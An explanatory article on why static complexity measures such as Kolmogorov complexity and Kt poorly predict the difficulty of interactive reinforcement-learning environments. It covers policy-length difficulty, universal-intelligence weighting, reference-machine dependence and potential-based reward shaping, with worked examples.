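# The difficulty of interactive environments for reinforcement-learning agents

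## Environments, policies and what a static complexity measure is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by acting. An agent, usually a computer program, sends actions to an external system called the environment, which returns observations and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have framed mazes, board games, video games and robot control this way, and psychologists use much the same setup when they train animals with food.

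People who build or test reinforcement-learning agents need to know how difficult an environment is, because a test cannot distinguish between agents if every agent solves its tasks or none does. The usual way to measure a task's difficulty is to give it to many test-takers and count the successes, but José Hernández-Orallo (2026) points out in *Artificiality's First Exam* that this gives no figure for a task nobody has solved yet. This is why people want to estimate difficulty from the task itself, using its size or the length of its description, before any agent has tried it. This works well for some puzzles but much less well for environments, largely because an agent's actions change the problem it faces next.

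### The loop of action, observation and reward

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons and three cells, one of which contains a ball. The chimpanzee looks at the cells (the observation) and presses a button (the action). It gets a banana (a reward of 1) if the button matches the cell with the ball, and nothing (a reward of 0) otherwise. The ball is then placed in a random cell for the next round. The running record of rewards, observations and actions is the history. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. For example, the policy of pressing the button that matches the ball earns a banana every round, while the policy of always pressing the first button earns one in about a third of rounds.

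The chimpanzee's presses affect its bananas but not where the ball appears, so its environment is passive. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an environment that is not passive, a playground slide where the agent's current action determines which rewards are available in the next round. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. At the top, it slides down whatever action it takes, and earns sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. All rewards halve from one round to the next. If resting earns 1 unit in the first round, an agent that rests for two rounds collects 1.5 units, while one that climbs and then slides collects 8. An agent that compares only the next reward will still rest forever, because climbing earns nothing immediately.

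The slide has two states, bottom and top. A state summarizes the situation well enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. If the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, possibly with some randomness, the environment is a Markov decision process. Many board games and some mazes fit this definition. When the next observation depends on the last few observations and actions, treating each such sequence as a single state gives a Markov decision process again, but with many more states. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe caution that in many real problems the agent cannot see the full state, especially where other individuals have their own partial views. In those problems, a policy has to use the history.

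Comparing policies requires turning a stream of rewards into one number, the return. The return may be the sum of the rewards or their average, and the choice matters. *Universal Intelligence* describes a steady agent that earns 0.9 in every round and an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Discounting is a common way to set how much future rewards count. It multiplies a reward *i* steps ahead by γ^*i*, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. When chance plays a part, policies are judged by their expected return, the average over all the ways the interaction could go.

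Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as one game of chess. Between episodes, someone or something other than the agent resets the environment, returning it to its starting state whatever the agent has done. In a maze experiment, for example, the experimenter performs a reset by lifting the rat out and setting it down at the entrance. The rat walking back by itself doesn't count as a reset. This distinction matters mainly when a mistake can leave the rat somewhere it cannot walk back from.

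### Measures that need no agent

A static complexity measure is a number computed from the description of a task, without letting any agent act in it. The simplest measures count things such as the cells in a maze or the states in a decision process. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, reports that work on reinforcement learning and robotics has typically used such sizes as a stand-in for difficulty, and objects that these measures are informal and tied to one domain. It is hard to say what a maze with 400 cells and a card game with 400 states have in common beyond the number.

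Another candidate, from computational complexity theory, is how the computing time an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input, often in the worst case. This measure usually applies to a whole class of problems, but an agent faces one maze, which may be very different from the worst maze of the same size.

Description length is the most general of the static measures. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written out as a string of symbols, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer *U* produce it:

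K(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other, although for short strings that constant can exceed K itself. A worse problem is that no algorithm computes K for every string. Finding a short program for *x* gives an upper bound on K, but in general one cannot be sure that no shorter program exists.

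The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that one can compute. It charges for running time as well as length:

Kt(*x*) = min { ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

where *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that *p* takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. Suppose a 20-bit program prints *x* in 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program prints it in 4. The 20-bit program scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the 25-bit program scores 25 + 2 = 27, so if nothing beats them Kt is 27, even though K is no more than 20.

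Kt uses the logarithm of running time because of a universal search that Levin also described. The search runs candidate programs under a steadily growing budget of steps and gives larger shares to shorter programs. It reaches a program of length ℓ and running time *t* within about 2^ℓ × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ *t*. For the 25-bit program, this bound is about 134 million steps. Kt therefore measures the work needed to find a pattern by blind search, which is much closer to difficulty than length alone.

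Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted Kt to environments. They add the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond to any action in a set number of rounds. The measure is still static, with no term for what an agent must do to earn reward.

### Why Kt could grade letter series

Kt had its clearest success in the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. The test-taker sees the start of a letter series and supplies the next letter, as in some IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, reprints three of the items, with Kt values of 9, 12 and 14. The series at 9 is a, d, g, j. It takes every third letter, so the answer is m. The series at 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It interleaves two simpler series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other taking every second letter (a, c, e), so the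 answer is g.

A series entered the test only if no other pattern of similar simplicity continued it differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because two rules fit it and neither is clearly simpler. "The *n*th letter *n* times" gives c next, while "one a, then each later letter twice" gives d. Without this requirement, a solver could find a reasonable pattern and still get the item wrong.

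In preliminary trials, people succeeded less often as Kt rose, and their scores correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test. The 2026 paper revives the method for language models. Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the reference machine instead of a very simple computer. A "program" is now a phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and its length in bits reflects how little probability the model assigns to those words after the terms already shown. Over 51 series and twelve language models, the rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79. Program length without the time term gave −0.78, so length accounts for nearly all of the correlation on these items.

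*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) argues that a number computed in advance worked so well for the C-test because the task and its solution were the same thing. The short program that generates a series such as a, d, g, j describes the puzzle and is also what the solver has to discover, so measuring the complexity of the task also measures that of the solution. On the solver's side, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) argues that a general policy for continuing letter series would be a kind of Levin search through possible patterns, and that the logarithm of the number of steps in such a search is closely related to Kt.

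It also helped that a guess had no consequences. A person who answers k to the series at 9 can go on to the same next item as a person who answers m. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, count this against the C-test as a measure of intelligence, since success in the world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They would rather test agents in environments where actions affect what follows. The 2026 test has the same limit because it still consists only of sequences. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step and proposes measuring each game's solution rather than its description.

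### Complexity and difficulty

That proposal rests on a distinction between complexity and difficulty, which one can ignore for letter series. Complexity is a property of the environment or its description, while difficulty is the effort an agent needs to find a policy that does well enough. In an interactive task, one can measure either the program that runs the environment or the policy that earns reward in it, and the two may differ greatly in complexity. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but knowing them does not tell a player which moves to make. Conversely, an environment may be intricate in ways that barely affect the reward. Hernández-Orallo identifies difficulty with the length of the simplest acceptable policy, meaning one whose expected return is within a stated tolerance of the maximum.

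The ten-step lock is a toy environment that shows how little a description can reveal. It has ten positions in a row and a goal after the tenth. At each position the agent can pull a left or a right lever, one of which is correct. The builder chose the correct lever for each position in advance. The agent can see its position but does not know which levers are correct. A correct pull moves it forward one position, and a correct pull at the tenth takes it to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. A reset returns the agent to position one without changing the correct levers.

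The rules so far don't specify what happens after a wrong pull, so the lock can have three versions. In the stay-put version, the agent remains where it is and can try again. In the send-back version, it returns to position one. In the trap version, it enters a place that it cannot leave and that never gives a reward, like the wrong door in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which leads to a part of the environment with no way back. All three versions have the same ten positions, two actions and correct levers, and a programmer could turn one into another by changing a single line. But after a wrong pull at position nine, the agent can try that position again in the stay-put version, must work its way back from position one in the send-back version, and cannot earn any reward in the trap version until somebody resets the lock.

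In the 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo set out why interactive tasks are harder to grade than sequences. The passage reviews earlier work and contains no proofs or measurements. Difficulty depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve and on how the environment assigns rewards, which may not fit that goal. Reward scales also differ between environments, so an average over several can give more weight to those with larger rewards. Each action leads into a different subenvironment, the environment that remains after a given history, so the result may depend on one wrong action near the start. Some researchers have therefore argued for ergodic environments, in which the agent can always recover. Finally, it can take many steps to estimate how much reward a policy brings, whereas anyone can check at a glance that m continues the sequence a, d, g, j.

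## Proofs and counterexamples: why a complex environment can be easy

The complexity of the ten-step lock can be measured by the length of the program that runs it, the list of ten pulls that reaches the goal, or the policy of an agent that already knows the levers. The choice matters little for the lock, because each of these has to contain the same ten levers. In other environments, the program can be enormously longer than the policy. It can be proved in a few steps that the policy is never enormously longer than the program, at least if we ignore computing time.

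### A bound in one direction

In the 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo uses Kolmogorov complexity to define all three candidates. The complexity of the environment, K(μ), covers the states, the rules for moving between them, the observations and the rewards. It also covers any other players, so chess against a crafty opponent is more complex than chess against one that always plays the first legal move on a list. The complexity of the solution is that of the simplest action sequence, α\*, that earns the highest possible return in an episode of *t* steps. The third candidate is the complexity of the simplest policy, π\*, that earns the same return.

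Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that a program can simulate it and compute the return. One can then build a program that prints a best action sequence from three parts:

1. The shortest program for the environment, which is K(μ) bits long. It is enough to simulate any episode.
2. The number of steps in the episode, which takes K(*t*) bits.
3. Instructions to try every possible sequence of *t* actions in the simulation, work out the return of each, and print the first sequence with the highest return. These instructions are the same for every environment, so their length is a constant, *c*.

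The simplest best sequence cannot be more complex than the one this program prints, so

K(α\*) ≤ K(μ) + K(*t*) + *c*

For the lock, the instructions amount to 1,024 simulated episodes. The K(*t*) term is usually small. Even for an episode of a million steps, writing *t* in binary takes only 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

The bound for policies follows in the same way. The program plays the best sequence one action at a time instead of printing it, which makes the program a policy. This policy earns the highest return and is only slightly longer than the environment's own program. A simple environment therefore always has a simple best policy.

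A complex environment, however, need not have a complex best policy. The proof shows how to turn a program for the environment into a program for the best actions, but in general the environment can't be recovered from the best actions. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives an extreme example, an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations where the reward is always the maximum, so a policy that does nothing is optimal. Adding a million bits of structure to the observations would not make the best policy any longer, so K(μ) sets no lower limit on the complexity of the solution.

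### Chess and the cost of computing

A short policy may still be useless in practice, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time. The rules of chess are short, so if the opponent's program is also short, the proof gives a short policy that plays perfectly against it. The policy consists of the rules, the opponent's program and an instruction to try every sequence of moves. With unlimited time it would find the quickest win, but no existing computer could finish the search.

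Hernández-Orallo notes that the bound fails for measures such as Levin's Kt, which add the logarithm of the running time. It fails because the third step of the proof tries every action sequence. With two actions and 100 steps there are 2^100 sequences, so the running time adds 100 bits, whereas K(*t*) contributed only about seven. A bound of that size is useless, since anyone can write down 100 two-way choices in about 100 bits without knowing anything about the environment. A particular game may still have a quick way to find its best moves, and Hernández-Orallo expects that in many cases the best actions will remain easier to describe and compute than the environment. The exceptions are environments like chess, where simple rules lead to very intricate behavior.

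A low K(μ) guarantees that a short policy exists, but not that an agent could run that policy, let alone find it.

### The copying game

The complexity of the best action sequence does not measure difficulty, even though, unlike the complexity of the environment, it leaves out structure that does not affect the reward. In a counterexample from Hernández-Orallo, the environment shows the agent a 0 or a 1 in each round, following a fixed list that no program can compress, and rewards the agent for replying with the same digit. The best action sequence is therefore as incompressible as the list, although the agent only has to copy each digit it sees.

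Suppose the list has 1,000 digits. The environment's program has to contain them, so it is at least about 1,000 bits long. The only action sequence that earns every reward is the same list, so it also needs about 1,000 bits. But the policy "repeat the digit you see" takes only a few bits and earns every reward. The task in which a chimpanzee presses the button matching the ball is almost the same.

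The action sequence is complex here because it copies complex observations. A policy does not need to store those observations, because it can read each one as it arrives. The copying policy also stays the same length however many rounds the episode lasts, while the action sequence grows with each round. Policies also distinguish between agents that produce identical actions in different ways, such as one that follows a short rule and one that looks up each move in a huge table. A tester wants to know whether some simple agent can do well, which is a question about policies.

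### Three environments that look harder than they are

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already argued in 2010 that the relation runs one way, using three environments with high Kolmogorov complexity.

The first environment behaves without any pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its program is long because it has to store all 1,000 rounds. An agent with a large memory can record what happens and use the record. If it plays for 100,000 rounds, the patternless stretch is only 1% of its experience.

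The second environment gives the same observation and reward whatever the agent does, except in rounds whose number is a power of two. In those rounds, both depend on a complicated formula over the agent's earlier actions. The first million rounds contain just 20 powers of two. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that never works out the formula loses at most 20 units of reward in a million rounds, which barely changes its average reward.

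Both of these tricks also work with strings, where a long program can hide a simple repetition or a few rare exceptions. The third environment has no counterpart among strings, because an agent sees only the part of an environment that its actions reach, while someone who reads a string sees all of it. There are two actions, and nearly every sequence of them leads to a very simple subenvironment, but one particular sequence of *n* actions leads to a complex one. An agent that acts at random follows that sequence with probability 1/2^*n*. At *n* = 20 that is 1 in 1,048,576, so the agent will almost certainly see a simple environment, even though the full program is long.

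How easy it is to do well in the third environment depends on where the rewards are. If every subenvironment gives the same reward, the agent loses nothing by missing the complex one. If only the complex one gives reward, the agent must get through a 20-step lock and then solve a further problem. A random agent would still find its surroundings simple, but it would get almost no reward. The example shows that K(μ) can greatly overstate the complexity an agent encounters, but the environment is easy to do well in only if the hidden part has no special reward.

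Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that if agents usually see only simple fragments of complex environments, a test that also favors environments with short programs will consist almost entirely of trivial patterns.

### Weighting environments by their simplicity

They were objecting to the definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*, which scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity:

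Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. This total must not exceed 1. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one of 20 bits about one millionth. A computer that can only play chess gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

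They use the environment with constant maximum reward to distinguish complexity from difficulty, and they describe a difficult problem as one whose simplest good solution is complex. They still weight environments by complexity, because an agent applies Occam's razor to its model of the whole environment, including the parts that never affect its reward. This is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it makes the weights a poor measure of how hard each environment is.

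Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that these weights would make a poor test. An environment of complexity 1 would come up in half of all draws. By their estimate, the roughly 16 environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen".

Adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 gives 94%, close to the 95% figure, but that sum has one environment at each length, so it covers four environments, not 16. The weights come from a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so 16 programs of at most four bits would have all the weight. The share also depends heavily on the code. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo considers programs written in fixed-length characters, with one character reserved to mark the end. With four-bit characters, the only program of at most four bits is the end mark by itself, which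 has a weight of 1/16, or about 6%. If every program produces a different environment, reaching half of the total weight takes all the programs of up to 44 bits.

So the simplest environments need not dominate as much as the 2010 estimate suggests. But no code removes the problem completely, because the weights must add up to a finite total and so have to shrink beyond some level of complexity. Hernández-Orallo argues, however, that a tester would normally want hard tasks to count for at least as much as easy ones.

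Researchers have proposed ways to flatten the weights. Bill Hibbard suggested excluding environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it is unclear where to set the minimum, that the test needs simple environments to measure weak agents at all, and that large environments usually take longer to give a reliable result. They also mention a scheme by Chris Wallace in which the weights fall very slowly but still add up to 1. Such changes give complex environments more weight, but they do not help identify difficult ones, because an environment that always gives the maximum reward can be arbitrarily complex.

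### The length of the simplest acceptable policy

The 2014 note measures the simplest acceptable policy instead. Let *R*(π, μ) be the result of policy π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be the tolerance. The difficulty of the environment is then

*D*(μ) = min { ℓ(π) : E[*R*(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

This gives sensible answers for most of the examples so far. The copying game has a difficulty of a few bits, however long its list of digits is. An environment that always gives the maximum reward has the lowest possible difficulty, since any policy succeeds. If no policy can reach 1 − ε, the difficulty is infinite.

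Every policy also has a level of difficulty above which it always fails. For example, a policy of 80 bits cannot be acceptable in an environment of difficulty 81, because if it were, the difficulty would be 80 or less. There is no such limit for environment complexity, K(μ), because a policy that does nothing can succeed in environments of any complexity.

The tolerance is needed because the best policy can be a poor guide to difficulty. In the 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with an invented distribution of policies. The highest return first appears at a complexity of 30, but some policies do almost as well at a complexity of 14. Without the tolerance, the difficulty would be 30, and a tiny change in the rewards could lower it to 14. The maximum may also be hard to calculate, and if it were required, a very good agent would fail because of one small slip.

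Hernández-Orallo applies the tolerance to the expected result, not to each attempt, so an acceptable policy may sometimes fail. In the ten-step lock, a policy that stores the correct lever for nine steps and picks at random on the tenth reaches the goal half the time. It has one fewer lever to store, and it is acceptable with ε = 0.5 but not with ε = 0.1.

A difficulty figure for a particular game means very little without the tolerance ε. If a game gives an agent 0.6 for taking part and 1 for playing well, it is trivial at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 0.1 the agent has to learn to play. According to the note, the exact value of ε matters little, because one can always rescale an environment's results, and one could even fix ε at 0.5 for every task. That may be fine for the theory, but it is less suitable for grading a particular game.

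### Three locks with one answer

This definition misses the differences between the three versions of the lock. If each episode lasts ten steps, an agent reaches the goal only if all ten pulls are correct, because too few steps remain after a wrong pull in any version. Any policy therefore earns the same return in all three, and the shortest acceptable policy is also the same. Unless the levers follow a pattern, that policy needs about ten bits for the levers and a few more for the instruction to pull them in order.

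The locks still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent that has to discover the levers by trying them. The definition measures the length of the answer, which is only part of the effort of finding it. Hernández-Orallo's later work adds terms for searching and checking.

The result also depends on the time limit. If the agent has unlimited time and the return depends only on whether it reaches the goal, random pulling will eventually open both the stay-put and the send-back lock. Hernández-Orallo counts a truly random policy as simple, so both locks become easy. The trap lock's difficulty stays at ten bits, because random pulls have only a 1-in-1,024 chance of opening it. The stay-put and send-back locks have the same difficulty by this measure, although a random agent takes far longer to open the send-back lock.

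### Which machine should set the scale?

All of these lengths depend on the computer or programming language used. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but that change can matter much more for weights than for complexities. Adding ten bits to the complexity of a 10,000-bit environment hardly matters, while lowering K by ten bits multiplies the weight 2^(−K) by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much damage this can do. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run and that achieves the highest possible universal intelligence when the agent and the test use the same reference machine. They constructed an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this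 environment nearly all the weight, say 99.9%. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. The weight of every other environment falls by a factor of 1,000, as if its program had become about ten bits longer.

They also proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An intelligence score of this kind is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen reference machine.

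Legg and Hutter anticipated part of the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that the new machine and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

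Difficulty as policy length is less exposed to this problem. A designer can still invent a language that encodes one favored policy in a single bit, which makes the environment it solves look trivial. But the new language need only make every other policy one bit longer, so the rest of the scale barely changes. Switching between languages that can simulate each other with short programs may erase a difference between 12 and 14 bits, but not one between 12 and 12,000. The problem partly returns when a tester combines results from many environments of equal difficulty, because Hernández-Orallo again uses 2^(−K) to weight the environments within each level. However, the trivial and hopeless environments are now at the extremes of the scale, where the tester can leave them out.

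### Measures that nobody can compute exactly

Legg and Hutter defend using K, even though it is not computable, by separating a definition from a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity of any kind, and nobody can check for every kind. But if randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the ideal definition and approximate it, for instance with Kt. This substitution has a drawback for studying difficulty, because the bound proved above does not hold for Kt.

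One could look for the shortest acceptable policy by trying policies in order of length, but some programs run forever without choosing an action, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Limiting the number of computing steps solves that problem, but the search can still take a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo quotes an objection from Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who point out that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. They preferred to draw environment programs at random and use them directly, without knowing how complex the environments were.

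Hernández-Orallo replies that the objection concerns the complexity of environments, not of policies, and that designers should be willing to use a lot of computing time before a test so that agents don't waste theirs on thousands of useless tasks. Psychologists already do this when they try out test items and discard the doubtful ones. The second reply is stronger than the first, because a search through policies also grows exponentially with their length. The search is feasible for short policies, but at 200 bits, which Hernández-Orallo suggests as a more than sufficient maximum for a test, there are up to 2^200 candidates, too many to try. For an environment that hard, the best available figure is usually the length of the shortest acceptable policy found so far, and a shorter one may exist.

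## Analysis of goals and rewards: how the same environment becomes easier or harder

A designer can make an environment much easier or harder by changing only the reward, while the environment responds to every action as before. In the trap version of the ten-step lock, a wrong pull leaves the agent stuck until the next reset. An agent that pulls levers at random reaches the goal in about one episode in 1,024 and ends up in the trap in the rest, so it would almost always succeed if the task were to end up in the trap. A static complexity measure gives both tasks nearly the same value, because they differ only in the rule for the reward.

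### Paying at the end or at every step

The timing of rewards matters even when the goal stays the same. Suppose an agent knows that there are ten positions with two levers each, and that the correct levers never change. It can't see its position, so it learns only from its rewards, and the environment resets after every ten actions. The average number of episodes it needs to first reach the goal, including the successful one, depends on when it receives those rewards.

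Take first a sparse reward, which comes only rarely, in this case only at the goal. A failed episode then rules out just one sequence of ten pulls. There are 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, all equally likely to be correct, and the agent can do no better than try them one by one without repeating any. The correct sequence is as likely to come first as last, so the average is

(1 + 2 + … + 1,024) / 1,024 = 1,025 / 2 = 512.5 episodes.

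Now take a dense reward, which comes at many steps. Every correct pull earns 0.1, so a perfect episode still earns 1. The rewards stop at the first wrong pull, which shows the agent where it went wrong, and with only two levers it then knows the right one. In the next episode it repeats everything it has learned and guesses from there on. It never makes the same mistake twice, so each position costs it at most one failed episode, with probability 1/2. Adding the final, successful episode gives

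10 × 1/2 + 1 = 6 episodes.

The gap grows quickly with the length of the lock. With *n* positions, the averages are (2^*n* + 1)/2 and *n*/2 + 1. At 20 positions they are about 524,000 and 11.

Dense rewards help here because they give the agent information it cannot get any other way. An agent that can see its position notices at once when it falls into the trap. If it also knows that the goal lies beyond the tenth position, it needs only six episodes on average, even with the sparse reward.

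### Hints and results

Dense rewards change the task if they also count as the score. An agent that makes nine correct pulls and then a wrong one earns 0.9, which is acceptable with a tolerance of 0.1, even though the agent never reaches the goal.

*Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) avoids this problem by separating rewards from results. Each episode has a result between 0 and 1, which need not depend on the rewards along the way. In a maze, for example, one agent may go straight to the exit without any rewards, while a slower one may need many encouraging rewards and still not find it. The rewards are hints, and the result depends on whether the agent gets out. If the 0.1 rewards in the lock are also only hints, the goal is unchanged and the agent still needs only six episodes.

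The separation is harder to maintain in training because most learning algorithms maximize whatever rewards they receive. *RSPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, handles this by using dense rewards to guide exploration and the outcome reward as the final objective.

Hints can lead an algorithm away from the goal if it maximizes them. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 unit for every step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 units for every step in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 unit each time it goes forward and back. With no time limit or discounting, it can collect more by doing this forever than by going to the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998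 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point.

### Reward shaping that keeps the best policy

Adding extra rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

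*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that in a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal with these extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ = 1. If an episode passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

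because all the potentials in between cancel. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). As *TACO* (2026) points out, this amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the factor γ in the formula makes the terms cancel in the same way. The condition on final states matters, since otherwise an agent could profit from ending an episode in a state with a high potential.

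If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 in total, just as it did before shaping.

The lock shows how much shaping can help. If the potential is 0.1 for each correct pull so far, and 0 in the trap and at the goal, the first nine correct pulls earn 0.1 each. The tenth earns the original reward of 1 minus the lost potential of 0.9, which is also 0.1. A wrong pull cancels everything the agent has earned in that episode. A perfect episode therefore earns 1 and any other earns 0, as with the sparse reward, but the average number of episodes falls from 512.5 to 6. Any measure of difficulty based only on the return of each sequence of pulls will rate the two versions as equally hard.

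Many algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as a good first guess, while a bad one can slow learning considerably, although neither changes the best policy.

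Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best expected return from each state. An agent with that potential can choose the action with the highest immediate reward, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the environment. Designers therefore use estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' test environments, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. They estimated the return from a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

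Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Some other bonuses are still harmless. The plain 0.1 for each correct pull is not potential-based, since the agent keeps its earlier bonuses after a wrong pull, but the correct sequence still earns the most. The risk matters more now that some designers have language models write the rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that two such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, use general bonuses that the theorem does not cover, so poor output from the language model can change which policy is best.

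### The time horizon

The better policy can change with the time horizon, as with the steady agent and the explorer in *Universal Intelligence*. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) uses a similar pair of agents to calculate the discount factor at which the ranking changes. One immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle. The other averages 0.1 for 90 cycles while it looks for the best behavior, then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000.

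Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed end. With a discount factor of γ, a constant reward of 1 is worth *A* = γ/(1 − γ) in total. The steady agent's return is 0.5*A*, and the searching agent's is

0.1*A*(1 − γ^90) + *A*γ^90.

Setting the two equal and dividing by *A* gives 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.9γ^90, so γ^90 = 4/9 and γ ≈ 0.991. The steady agent has the higher return below this value and the searching agent has the higher return above it. The result is sensitive to small changes in γ. The searching agent's return is equivalent to a constant reward of about 0.46 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.67 at γ = 0.995.

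Stopping a test at cycle 100 therefore favors agents that quickly find something decent, while running it to cycle 1,000 favors agents that search for something better.

### Tolerance, scale and balance

The tolerance that makes a policy acceptable also depends on where the reward scale starts. The game that gives 0.6 for taking part and 1 for playing well, for example, is trivial at a tolerance of 0.5. In the 2013 paper, Hernández-Orallo avoids this by measuring from the average return of all policies, *R*_mean, to the highest return, *R*_max. With a tolerance of ε, a policy then has to earn at least

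*R*_mean + (1 − ε)(*R*_max − *R*_mean).

If nearly all policies just take part, the average return is about 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.5 requires a return of 0.8, so taking part is no longer enough. But the result now depends on which policies the average includes, so the tester has to specify them.

Multiplying all the rewards in an environment by the same positive number does not affect which policy is best, but it can change how agents rank by total score across several environments. If one game has a maximum score of 1 and another has a maximum of 100, an agent with a perfect score in the first and half the points in the second has a total of 51. It ranks below an agent that scores 0 in the first and 60 in the second. Rescaling both games to run from 0 to 1 reverses the order, with totals of 1.5 and 0.6.

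Adding the same number to every reward is riskier. In a maze where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent leaves, the best policy is to leave quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, each step gives +1 and the best policy is never to leave. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses for each step can favor longer episodes in this way.

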